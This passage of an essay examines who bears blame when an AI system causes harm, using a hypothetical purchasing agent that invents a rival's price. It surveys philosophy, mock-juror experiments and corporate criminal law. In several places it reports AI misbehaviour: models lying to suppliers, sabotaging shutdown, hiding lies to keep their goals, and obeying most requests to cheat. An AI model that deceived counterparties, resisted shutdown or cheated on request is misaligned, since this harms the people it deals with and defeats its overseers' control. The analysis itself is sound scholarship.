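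| Authorising | Owning, providing or regulating the system | The wholesaler and the managers who approved its use |
| Designing | Creating or manufacturing the system, or making policy for it | The developer, and whoever wrote its instructions |

Each role carries a duty to take care before the system goes into use, and possibly some responsibility after it does harm. But List thinks these responsibilities may not add up to what a human would have borne for the same act. For example, the employee may have followed the rules, the managers asked sensible questions, and the developer tested the model thoroughly.

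List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in "high-stakes settings" only if either the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. Money, guarantees or insurance might have to back this responsibility so that victims can collect compensation. As a fallback, he suggests strict liability for owners or operators. He also endorses Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's idea of an "ethical black box", a device like an aircraft's flight recorder that would let investigators reconstruct the system's decisions. This would have helped the supplier, whose case depends on records that the wholesaler holds. The rest of the proposal might not help much, because society decides which settings are high-stakes and is unlikely to include the soft drinks trade.

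*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List, objects to both halves of the licence. It calls the demand for moral AI too onerous, because doctors and hospitals often misdiagnose or accidentally injure patients, and a diagnostic system that did better would save lives even without moral judgment. Regulators could monitor the system and withdraw it if it became dangerous. The comment also describes AI capable of reasoning as largely conceptual, which is no longer true, but the argument about diagnosis doesn't depend on this. However, List's licence would also allow the diagnostic system if somebody accepted liability for it, so the objection succeeds only if the transfer of liability is unacceptable too.

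The comment argues that transferring responsibility for an AI system's harm to a person is fair only if there is already an independent reason for that person to pay. List supposes that no human being was fully responsible for the harm, so making one person pay in full assigns them more responsibility than anyone has, just so that somebody has it. Company directors have agreed to take on duties beyond their personal faults, and they are part of the company in a way that a programmer is not part of an AI system, where nobody stands out as the right person to hold responsible. The comment concludes that the independent reason will in practice be the ordinary one for holding companies responsible, so AI needs no special rule.

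In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest a way to supply the missing reason: a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. A general who did this would at least have consented, which meets part of the comment's objection. But consent can make someone liable for a harm without making them its author, as when a friend agrees to pay my parking fines.

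In the purchasing case there are independent reasons to make the wholesaler pay. It chose the software, set its goal, could have supervised it, and kept the money that the false quote saved. The comment is partly right, because these are ordinary reasons that would also apply if the buyer were human. A licence could still help by settling beforehand which of several possible parties will pay, so that the wholesaler and the developer don't each send the supplier to the other.

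The comment is less convincing when it says that existing strict liability covers much smaller harms than an AI system might cause in war. International conventions from the 1960s make the operators of nuclear power stations strictly liable for accidents, though countries may cap the amount. For medicine, the comment instead proposes no-fault insurance, which compensates patients without blaming anyone. That seems sensible for a hospital, where nobody profits from a wrong diagnosis. But in the purchasing case, an insurance fund would pay the supplier and let the wholesaler keep its discount.

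### Denying responsibility to robots and groups alike

If List is wrong about what makes something fit for blame, the first half of his licence is pointless, since no machine could qualify. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue against the moral responsibility of robots and groups alike. Their main objection to robots is that even one with every capacity of a moral agent would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, because other people engineered its values. Human beings don't choose their upbringing either, but they can usually reflect on the values it gave them and reject some.

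This is a good objection to blaming the purchasing agent, because the wholesaler can change the agent's goal by editing a sentence. It is weaker against blaming a company, since many old companies now do something their founders never thought of.

Others hold that only conscious beings can be responsible. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, holds that group agents have no conscious experience. If he is right, this requirement would exclude companies as well. But List denies that responsibility requires consciousness. He thinks consciousness may matter for whether something has moral rights, but that an observer can detect from outside whether it can judge options and act on those judgments.

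Which side is right may depend on what it means to hold someone responsible. On one account Matthias mentions, people are responsible if they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, and it is hard to see why this requires consciousness. On the other, which goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, people are responsible if it is appropriate to resent them or be grateful to them. When we resent wrongdoers, we seem to demand that they feel some guilt, and a company or a program without experiences can't feel any. Someone who takes this view could still support fining the ferry company, but would have to justify the fine by its effects, without claiming that the company deserved it.

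In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) tries to avoid these disputes by proposing criteria for purely legal responsibility and suggesting that machines might have "quasi-responsibility". This may be enough to decide who pays compensation, but the supplier could not use it to determine whether anyone had done wrong.

### Whether a machine can be punished

Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, argues that nobody can hold a machine responsible because nobody can punish it. The conclusion doesn't follow quite so directly, since a clerk who commits fraud and dies the next day can't be punished but was still responsible. Sparrow's argument is stronger if it is limited to things that punishment could never affect, because blaming them would have no practical consequences for them.

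A fine reduces a company's assets, bad publicity drives away customers, and a regulator can suspend its licence. The company's members notice these losses and may change how it works. The purchasing agent has no money, so the wholesaler would pay any fine a court imposed on it. Suppliers who heard about the false quote would distrust the wholesaler. The instance involved has probably stopped running. Deleting the system would mostly hurt the wholesaler, which would have to buy another one.

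The developer could retrain the model to stop it inventing quotes. This might protect future suppliers better than any fine, but it probably would not be a sanction. A sanction is meant partly to give an agent a reason, before it acts, to do the right thing. Retraining is more like repairing a faulty scale, because it changes the model's tendencies directly, whether or not the model sees any reason to change. It also affects every later conversation with the new version, but does nothing to the instance that lied.

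Retraining could deter a system that foresaw it and wanted to keep its present goals. Such a system may be possible, since some models have sabotaged attempts to shut them down. But it would also have a reason to hide its lies, and an owner who gave it these traits to make it punishable would make it more dangerous.

Companies can undergo something like retraining too. The Law Commission's scheme for a new offence of corporate killing would have let courts order remedial action after a conviction. With such an order, the court tells people in the company what went wrong, and they can understand the order, dispute it or refuse to comply. An order to retrain the purchasing agent would also have to go to people, at the developer or the wholesaler, and they would face any penalty for ignoring it.

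### Denying that there is a gap

Some philosophers think that AI systems create no special responsibility gap. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) criticises the claim that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle because using them necessarily creates such a gap. One way to resist this claim is to ask how autonomous the machines are. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses a definition under which a strongly autonomous robot acts for its own reasons and draws on its past experience. Such a robot would be close to a moral agent and might bear the blame itself. A robot that merely carries out its users' wishes looks like a tool, and its users would be to blame. A gap could arise only for systems in between, such as a robot that acts for its own reasons but lacks something else that responsibility requires. The purchasing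 agent may well be one of these systems.

Himmelreich accepts that there are systems in between but denies that they put harm beyond human control. He imagines a commander who orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. It mistakenly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Three claims about this case cannot all be true:

- The commander did not control whether the drone bombed these soldiers.
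- People are responsible only for what they control.
- The commander is responsible for the bombing of these soldiers.

Believers in the gap give up the third claim. Himmelreich replies that the commander can be responsible for something slightly different, namely imposing a risk. On his definition, someone controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if they gave a certain order and would not happen if they didn't. The commander lacks this control over the bombing of these particular soldiers, because in a similar situation the drone might have chosen another target or none. But she does control whether the drone is deployed to make such choices, and therefore controls the risk.

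Matthias had dismissed a similar idea in 2004. He wrote that even if 97 per cent of lifts work within one per cent of their best performance, this does not rule out errors, and so does not help to assign responsibility. Himmelreich's argument is stronger. A drunk driver doesn't control whether a child runs into the road, but is to blame for driving in a condition that made an accident more likely. Similarly, the wholesaler did not control whether its software would lie to this supplier on this day, but it did control whether a system that sometimes invents quotes wrote to suppliers unsupervised. If its managers had read about such systems lying in tests and gone ahead anyway, their fault would be close to recklessness.

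This closes many supposed gaps, but not all. Suppose the managers had tested the software carefully, found no lies, and had staff check a sample of its messages. They would still have controlled a small risk, but a reasonable one to take. If the software then lied, nobody would be to blame, although a clerk who told the same lie would have been. Someone who denies that there are gaps could call this an accident, like the loss of the vehicle on Mars, but here the wholesaler would have gained the same from the accident as from a fraud.

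Matthias originally worried that manufacturers and operators would take the blame for machines they could not control. Nearly twenty years after his article, he told the Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

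## How people share out blame between humans and machines

Philosophers disagree about whether machines or companies are fit to be blamed, but jurors, customers and managers assign blame anyway. If people blame the purchasing agent for the invented quote, they may blame the wholesaler less. They may also blame the employee who was supposed to monitor the software. Experiments have found some support for both possibilities.

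### The Jarvis experiment

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared how people judge a human, a company and an AI system that do the same thing. Participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company, Shill & Co., and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot "who can take his own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. Then either a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill. Each participant read one of the twelve versions. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the United States and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or rushed.

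Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They also rated whether Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, wanted to, and did so intentionally. Jarvis's knowledge mattered far more than the kind of agent Jarvis was. People thought the action wrong if Jarvis knew about the pollution and not wrong otherwise, and they blamed the company about as much as the employee. They ascribed knowledge and desire to all three kinds of agent about equally. Stuart and Kneer do not analyze the answers about intention separately.

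Stuart and Kneer tested whether people who say that a robot knows something are only speaking loosely. They gave participants four wordings on one screen: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware. Participants did not prefer the cautious wordings for the robot any more than for the employee. However, the story had already told them whether Jarvis knew, so they may just have accepted what they were told. A jury in the purchasing case would have to work out from the records whether the software knew the quote was false.

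When people fell ill, though, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company. They also blamed it less than a robot whose fertiliser had hurt nobody, although this difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody is hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible. That is plausible, but they did not ask how much blame Shill & Co. deserved, so their experiment cannot show whether blame moved from the robot to the humans behind it, or the other way.

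### Giving the machine a name and a hobby

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) measured blame for the humans as well. In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories about kinds of AI failure that have happened in real life, such as photo software labelling Black people as gorillas. They divided the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. The AI received only about 8 per cent on average, but people who saw more of a mind in it gave it more responsibility and the company less.

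This was only a correlation, so Joo then varied how human the AI seemed. In the second study, with 163 people, some read about an AI described as a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Others read the same story without these details. Participants rated each party separately from 1 to 7. The humanlike description raised the AI's average rating from 2.4 to 3.0, but the company's did not fall. In the third study, 101 people again divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the parties. An AI called Tony, who played the guitar, received 10 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a nameless one, and the company's share was 23 per cent instead of 29.

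The evidence that the company benefits is weak. In the third study, Joo tested only for changes in the predicted direction, and neither change would be significant on the usual two-sided test. The shares also had to add up to 100, so any rise in the AI's share had to lower someone else's. The fixed total is realistic in one way, though, because American juries often have to divide fault into percentages.

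### Taking the machine off the list

An American jury cannot assign a share of the fault to AI software, because the software is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where that share would go. The study gave 199 people in the United States two stories each about accidental harm involving generative AI. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that provided the AI, and the AI itself. They then divided it again after learning that the AI could not bear any.

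About 36 per cent put some fault on the AI in at least one story. One participant gave it 65 per cent because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame its provider separately. Three others began with identical answers about a leaked manuscript but revised them differently:

| | Victim | User | Company | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants at first | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
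| First participant, revised | 10% | 35% | 55% | |
| Second participant, revised | 12% | 41% | 47% | |
| Third participant, revised | 25% | 45% | 30% | |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The second scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. The third blamed the company less than before, even though the company had provided the AI.

Of the 97 answers that had put fault on the AI, 71 (73 per cent) moved at least part of it to the victim or the user. In only 26 of 95 (27 per cent) did the victim or user gain more than they would have if the remaining shares had been scaled up in proportion. The lower figure is a better measure of a real shift, because proportional scaling does not change how blame is divided among the victim, user and company. Even this figure may be too high, since every participant heard the announcement about the AI and some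 might have changed their answers without it.

Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing a mind in it. This doesn't quite contradict Joo's finding, because Joo asked about the AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that participants use every day.

If the supplier sued for careless supervision instead of fraud, the wholesaler would be in the user's position, so blame that moved to the user would reach the party that profited. The greater risk for the supplier is being blamed, as the victim, for believing the quote without checking it. Under the rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing. When Nguyen and colleagues explained rules like this to participants, only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold at which the payment changed. In one, a participant lowered the victim's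 fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough for the victim to be paid.

### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the system's reputation by taking the blame when the system goes wrong, despite having had little control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A blocked pipe had started the accident, and managers had known about problems with it for weeks without closing the reactor. Yet a newspaper soon ran the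 headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error", meaning the operators' error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but thinks the focus on them hid the part played by designers, managers and regulators.

Her more recent example is less clear. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and attention turned to the driver. But police found that she had been streaming a television programme, so she probably deserved at least some of the blame.

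Experiments can separate blame for an operator's real faults from blame for merely being there. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (*Cognition*, 2024) reports a series of experiments in which people blamed a human more for an AI system's mistake if the system had a manual mode, even when the human had no time to use it.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in four studies with about 1,800 people in total. In the stories participants were given, a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and it was unclear which member was at fault. Participants held a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. This was true even when they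 had to imagine being that human themselves. The reason seems to be that they thought the AI had less freedom to act, not that they saw less of a mind in it.

Operators themselves may not feel responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system offered them six, four, two or only one possible action. The last emergency always ended in a crash. Participants with only one option felt less responsible than those with more, but having six options rather than two made no clear difference. Participants judged the drone's developer about equally responsible however many options they had.

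This could be bad for a clerk at the wholesaler who has to approve hundreds of the purchasing agent's messages a day. She may feel she has no real choice, while everybody else sees that she has a button marked "reject". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same danger for a nurse whose job is to catch a medical chatbot's mistakes.

### Who chose the lie

Whether people blame a machine or the person using it seems to depend largely on who they think chose the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI agent that hacks into bank accounts for its user. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user only told it to make money and the AI came up with hacking, the ratings were 50 for the user and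 74 for the AI. An AI that chose the goal as well as the method received no more blame than one that chose only the method.

This may also explain why the bank experiments had different results. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had chosen the crime, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues did not say who had made the mistake, and their participants seem to have assumed that the human had the final say. Other studies also suggest that blame depends more on conduct and control than on whether the agent is a human or a machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, human or machine, and that the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), blame depended on who seemed to have the duty and the ability to prevent the harm, and a "reject" button makes the clerk seem to have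 both.

Blame also depends on which other parties are mentioned. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before. In another experiment, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 points to 28, even though participants rated each party separately and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. The two groups took part in different studies, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Still, it might help the wholesaler's lawyer to describe the purchasing agent as a model, a wrapper and a set of notes.

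A better test of the purchasing case would vary whether participants can tell from the records that the software made up the quote, and whether a clerk could have stopped the message. Participants would judge the clerk, the managers, the developer and the software separately. On the present evidence, people would probably put much of the blame on the software if it clearly chose the lie and nobody could have stopped it, and they would blame the clerk more if she could have stopped the message. They might blame the managers who set the goal fairly little in both cases.

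### Vague goals and cheating

Managers might also behave differently because they can leave the details to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a dice game. Each of 597 participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. The share who were honest depended on how they gave their instructions:

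| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| By the participant | about 95% |
| By a program following the participant's exact rules | about 75% |
| By a program trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| By a program with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who did. Köbis and colleagues think a vague goal makes cheating easier because people never have to spell out the lie. They also asked participants about their moral emotions, but the answers showed no clear pattern.

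The 15 per cent figure needs some care because anyone who turned the dial even one notch away from accuracy was counted as a cheat. Nobody used the dial to instruct a human, so the cheating may have had more to do with the vagueness of the instructions than with the machine. People also use other people in this way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which participants who had to share money picked human agents who would give little away. The paper's title reports the opposite effect for artificial agents in a different game, so delegating to a machine does not always make people behave worse.

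The purchasing agent takes instructions in ordinary language. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write such instructions for the dice game, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for humans and for machines. In a similar experiment on tax, people asked machines to declare 83 per cent of their income and humans 85 per cent.

The larger difference was in obedience. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent in the dice game and 60 per cent in the tax experiment. The four, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer models may refuse more often. But the newer models in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation lied to suppliers without being asked. The most effective remedy in the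 experiments was an explicit ban on the particular lie, placed at the end of the user's instructions. The wholesaler could easily add a ban on lying about competitors' prices.

A manager who tells software to cut costs without saying how may therefore get more cheating and be blamed less for it. This prediction about how people behave is tentative because the participants read short stories or played games for cents, and the mock jurors never heard lawyers or argued with one another. Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't follow that the manager deserves less blame.

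Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies and users who handle generative AI carelessly should be jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full award from either. Their experiment supports the practical claim that jurors would rarely invent fault to take advantage of such a rule. More experiments with mock jurors would not settle whether a company should have to pay the share of a user who has no money, which is a question of fairness and incentives. The law may even need to correct popular opinion, for example when people blame a driver for not using a manual mode that she had no time to use.

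## How the law gives a company a state of mind

A prosecutor who charges a company with fraud has to prove that the company had a guilty state of mind. A company has no brain, so judges and legislatures have devised rules of attribution. Most of these rules treat a human being's state of mind as the company's. They differ on whose state of mind counts and on whether a court may combine what several people knew.

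### Any employee's mind

American federal courts use a rule called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". A company is guilty of a crime if an employee or agent commits it in the course of the job, intending at least partly to benefit the company. In New York Central v. United States (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction on this basis after an assistant traffic manager gave sugar shippers illegal rebates on the published freight rate. The railroad objected that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders. The Court replied that companies now handled most interstate trade, and that Congress could hardly control them if they were immune from punishment. The federal statute banning the rebates expressly made railroads liable for their agents' acts, but lower courts later applied the same rule to federal crimes in general.

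The employee can be junior and can even be disobeying orders. In United States v. Hilton Hotels (1972), the purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it paid into a fund for attracting conventions to the city. His superiors had twice told him to take no part in the scheme. An appeals court still upheld the company's conviction under antitrust law.

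If the hotel had used software to deal with its suppliers, and the software had generated the threat, the prosecution could not have identified a guilty employee. Respondeat superior lets a court attribute the state of mind of a wide range of people to a company, but at least one of them must have had the guilty state of mind. At the wholesaler, nobody knew that the rival's lower price was false.

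### The directing mind and the senior manager

English courts took a much narrower view. In Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass (1971), a shop ran out of washing powder at the advertised reduced price and charged a customer the full price. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and "another person" was at fault. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the branch manager counted as another person because he was an employee of the company and not the company itself.

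Under this identification doctrine, a company has only the states of mind of the people who represent its "directing mind and will", according to *Corporate Prosecutions*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. In Serious Fraud Office v Barclays (2018), the High Court required such people to have full discretion to act independently of the board in the matter concerned. Even the bank's chief executive did not meet this test for the deals at issue, because the board had kept the final say. The doctrine therefore works best against small firms. If the owner of a two-person business lies to a customer, the law treats the business as having lied, but when an employee of a large bank lies, there may be nobody senior enough who knew about it. The manslaughter case over the *Herald of Free Enterprise* collapsed for this reason.

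Parliament has since widened the group of people whose crimes can be attributed to a company. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company was guilty of fraud, bribery and many other economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, replaced that provision and, as the law firm Willkie explains, extends the same test to all criminal offences. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* calls the section "a wholesale change to the common law", although it passed unamended and almost unnoticed. Ashfords' *A new era of corporate criminal liability* describes section 250 as an independent route to liability, so the identification doctrine survives, but prosecutors will now rarely need it.

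English law has gone further than American law in one respect. A company can be liable under section 250 even when it is the victim of its senior manager's crime, whereas respondeat superior normally requires an intent to benefit the company (Osborne Clarke, 2026). Good compliance procedures are not a defence under section 250.

None of this helps with the purchasing agent, because the Crown Prosecution Service's definition of a senior manager under the 2023 Act begins with "an individual", which excludes software. Osborne Clarke says that "senior manager" status depends on a person's real influence over decisions, not on job title. The wholesaler's software would still not qualify if it decided what to buy, from whom and at what price, even though it would then have more influence over purchasing than most managers do. As the wholesaler hands more decisions to its software, its senior managers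 make fewer and so have fewer chances to commit an offence.

Another English offence, failure to prevent fraud, seems more promising because it doesn't require fault by senior management. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty of it if an "associated person", such as an employee or contractor, commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent this. A wholesaler counts as large if it meets two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. However, according to the Crown Prosecution Service, an associated person must first have committed the underlying fraud. If no person knew that the quote was false, there was no such fraud, and a court would not consider whether the wholesaler's procedures were reasonable.

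### Adding up what employees know

Sometimes several employees each know part of the truth. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a customer of the bank withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by handing a teller several cheques that were each for less than $10,000. Federal law required the bank to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, and it reported none of these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The appeal court approved this instruction and upheld the bank's conviction.

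This collective knowledge doctrine stops companies from keeping themselves ignorant by dividing up their work. But it combines only knowledge. The offence also required the bank to have broken the rule wilfully, and the court relied on other evidence for that, including the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. Later courts have been wary of the doctrine. In 2010 a federal appeal court refused to let the government add together different employees' innocent knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. English judges had already rejected aggregation in the proceedings over the ferry disaster. Bant reports in *Rethinking Public Responsibility* that critics consider the approach unprincipled, and adds that it becomes impractical as software takes over employees' work.

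The critics have a point. Suppose one clerk at the wholesaler enters the rival's real price, ten dollars, in the records, another glances at an outgoing email that gives it as eight, and the two never speak. Together they know that the email is false, but neither has lied. On List's conditions, the company believes the email is false only if the combined information affects what it does. The bank's case was different because the bank had a legal duty to combine the information. The doctrine fails in the original purchasing case anyway, because it adds up the knowledge of people, and no employee saw the message. Only the software had both figures.

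### Corporate culture

Australia's Criminal Code Act 1995 depends less on finding a guilty individual. A company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or by showing that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance". Culture includes attitudes, rules and practices in the whole company or in the part where the offence took place.

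Suppose the wholesaler paid its buyers bonuses for every price cut, never asked how they got it, and laughed off complaints about invented quotes. A court could find that this culture permitted fraud, even if the directors had issued a written policy against lying. The provision therefore works well where people have bad habits that nobody ordered. It is less clear how it applies when software behaves badly. The Code attributes the conduct of an employee, agent or officer to the company, so a prosecutor would still have to connect the false message to something a person did, such as setting the software to work. A wholesaler with honest staff and untested purchasing software might also have a good culture in the ordinary sense.

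Prosecutors have seldom used the provision. Many other Australian statutes treat a company as having the state of mind of its officers, employees and agents. Like the American rule, these statutes require a single individual to have had that state of mind.

### Reading intent from systems

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, has developed the corporate culture idea into a general theory that she calls Systems Intentionality. According to Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, companies manifest their states of mind through their systems of conduct, policies and practices. She uses "manifest" to mean that a system both reveals and constitutes the company's intention. A court therefore doesn't need to find a person who had the intention.

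Her main example is a cook who follows a cake recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, and that the cook knows what flour is and how to beat an egg, because otherwise the recipe would succeed only by luck. The same inferences hold even if a food processor does the beating, or if a helper employed by someone else folds in the flour while hoping the cake will fail.

Now suppose the cook claims to be making cakes but produces pancakes. The first batch might be a mistake. If the cook goes on serving pancakes to customers for months without changing anything, it becomes hard to believe they were meant to be cakes. The recipe the cook really follows, including the steps left out, and the cook's response to the results are evidence of what the cook intends. Bant takes this last idea partly from French, who argued that a company's reaction to a harm bears on its responsibility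 for it.

Applied to companies, the theory has three parts:

- A company that runs a system generally intends the conduct that the system produces. Whether it also intends a particular result depends on the system's features.
- The company knows the features that the system needs in order to work.
- If the company says that the conduct was a mistake, it has to produce evidence of one.

Bant distinguishes this from the way courts treat human beings. A court infers what a person was actually thinking, but a company has no natural mind behind its conduct, so the court interprets its system objectively. This is close to the objective standard that the court applied to the farm sale in Lucy v. Zehmer. An obvious objection is that if a company "knows" whatever is plain from its systems, knowledge starts to look like negligence, because the court is asking what the company should have noticed. Bant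 can reply that the company chose the system and kept running it, which is more than carelessness. That reply is convincing for a system's central features but less so for its unusual failures.

### The college that removed its safeguards

Bant's theory received support in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The company ran Captain Cook College, which offered vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. Some people had enrolled without realising it or were plainly unsuitable for the courses. The college knew of this risk and had safeguards against it, such as telephoning new students and withdrawing those who never took part. It then removed safeguards, so more such people were still enrolled on the date it could claim their fees from the government.

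The consumer regulator sued the college for unconscionable conduct, a civil wrong under Australian consumer law, and won. Justice Gordon, citing Bant, wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, and found that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally. Justice Edelman reached the same result and called the approach "systems liability". The law firm Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* concludes that a court can infer a company's intentions from its systems.

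The two judges may disagree about which systems count as a company's own. Justice Edelman described a system that somebody built with the authority of senior people, and expressly included automated processes. Justice Gordon accepted that a system may develop "organically as a practice". Suppose a buyer at the wholesaler installs the purchasing agent without telling anyone senior, and within a year the whole department depends on it. The agent is then probably part of the wholesaler's system on Justice Gordon's view, but it might not be on a strict reading of Justice Edelman's words. Bant prefers the wider view, because otherwise senior staff could protect the company by not asking questions.

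*The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, a commentary published in Pursuit soon after the judgment, said the judgment's implications extended to wrongdoing through AI. They may, but the case is weak evidence for this, because the college's safeguards were ordinary procedures and people decided to remove them. One of those people, Blake Wills, had been acting chief executive, and the court also held him liable for being knowingly concerned in what the college did. So the judges did not have to decide whether a company can know something that no human in it knew. Bant accepts that the court only partly endorsed her theory.

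### Robodebt

Bant has also applied the theory to an automated system, although only as a thought experiment. From 2016 to 2020, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, but Robodebt used their annual income divided by 26.

This worked only for people with steady incomes. For example, someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and live on benefits for the other half. Their income for the year would be $26,000, so the scheme would treat them as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing. It would then demand repayment of benefits they had been fully entitled to.

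Ministers said they had not understood the scheme, and senior officials said much the same. Such denials are effective because showing that people should have known something does not prove that they knew it. The judge in a class action against the government thought the people responsible should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that it was "quite another thing" to prove they had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

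Bant avoids the problem by asking what the Australian state knew, as an organisation. It was plain from the scheme itself that it raised debts automatically, calculated them by averaging, and targeted people on benefits, who often have unstable incomes. Together these features guaranteed false debts. On her theory, the state therefore knew that it would make false claims, and it continued to know this because the core of the scheme never changed.

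Bant then looks at the steps around the calculation. Officials had long used averaging, but largely as a reason to investigate further. The new scheme removed the human check and made recipients prove they owed nothing, often with payslips from years earlier. The government could seize tax refunds to collect the money. When people challenged their debts before a tribunal and won, the government never appealed. The tribunal published only appeal decisions, so nobody else learned of these results. Bant concludes that the scheme was at least reckless, and arguably predatory, meaning that it aimed to raise money by exploiting people who could not defend themselves.

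The finding of recklessness seems right, because the state kept running a system that was certain to produce false debts even after people had complained. The predatory purpose is harder to establish. Bant argues that the scheme could not have been meant to recover genuine overpayments accurately, so it must have been meant to raise revenue. But a government might also want to recover genuine overpayments cheaply and not care how many innocent people it caught. That would be reckless but not predatory, and both descriptions fit the same system. Bant says a court should describe a system at the level of generality the legal issue requires, which leaves the court a good deal of room to choose.

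There is no need to suppose that Robodebt, which divided a number by 26, had beliefs or desires. If the Australian state was reckless, it was because of how it designed, used and defended the scheme. A company can likewise be liable for what its software does even if the software has no intent of its own.

### Software as part of the company's mind

In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that companies will become increasingly immune from liability as they replace employees with algorithms, because the law defines corporate misconduct in terms of employee misconduct. A bank whose loan officers reject applicants because of their race has discriminated on purpose. If an algorithm makes the same decisions for the same reason, there may be no officer whose purpose a court can attribute to the bank. The bank could then escape liability for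 the same harm, which gives it a new reason to automate.

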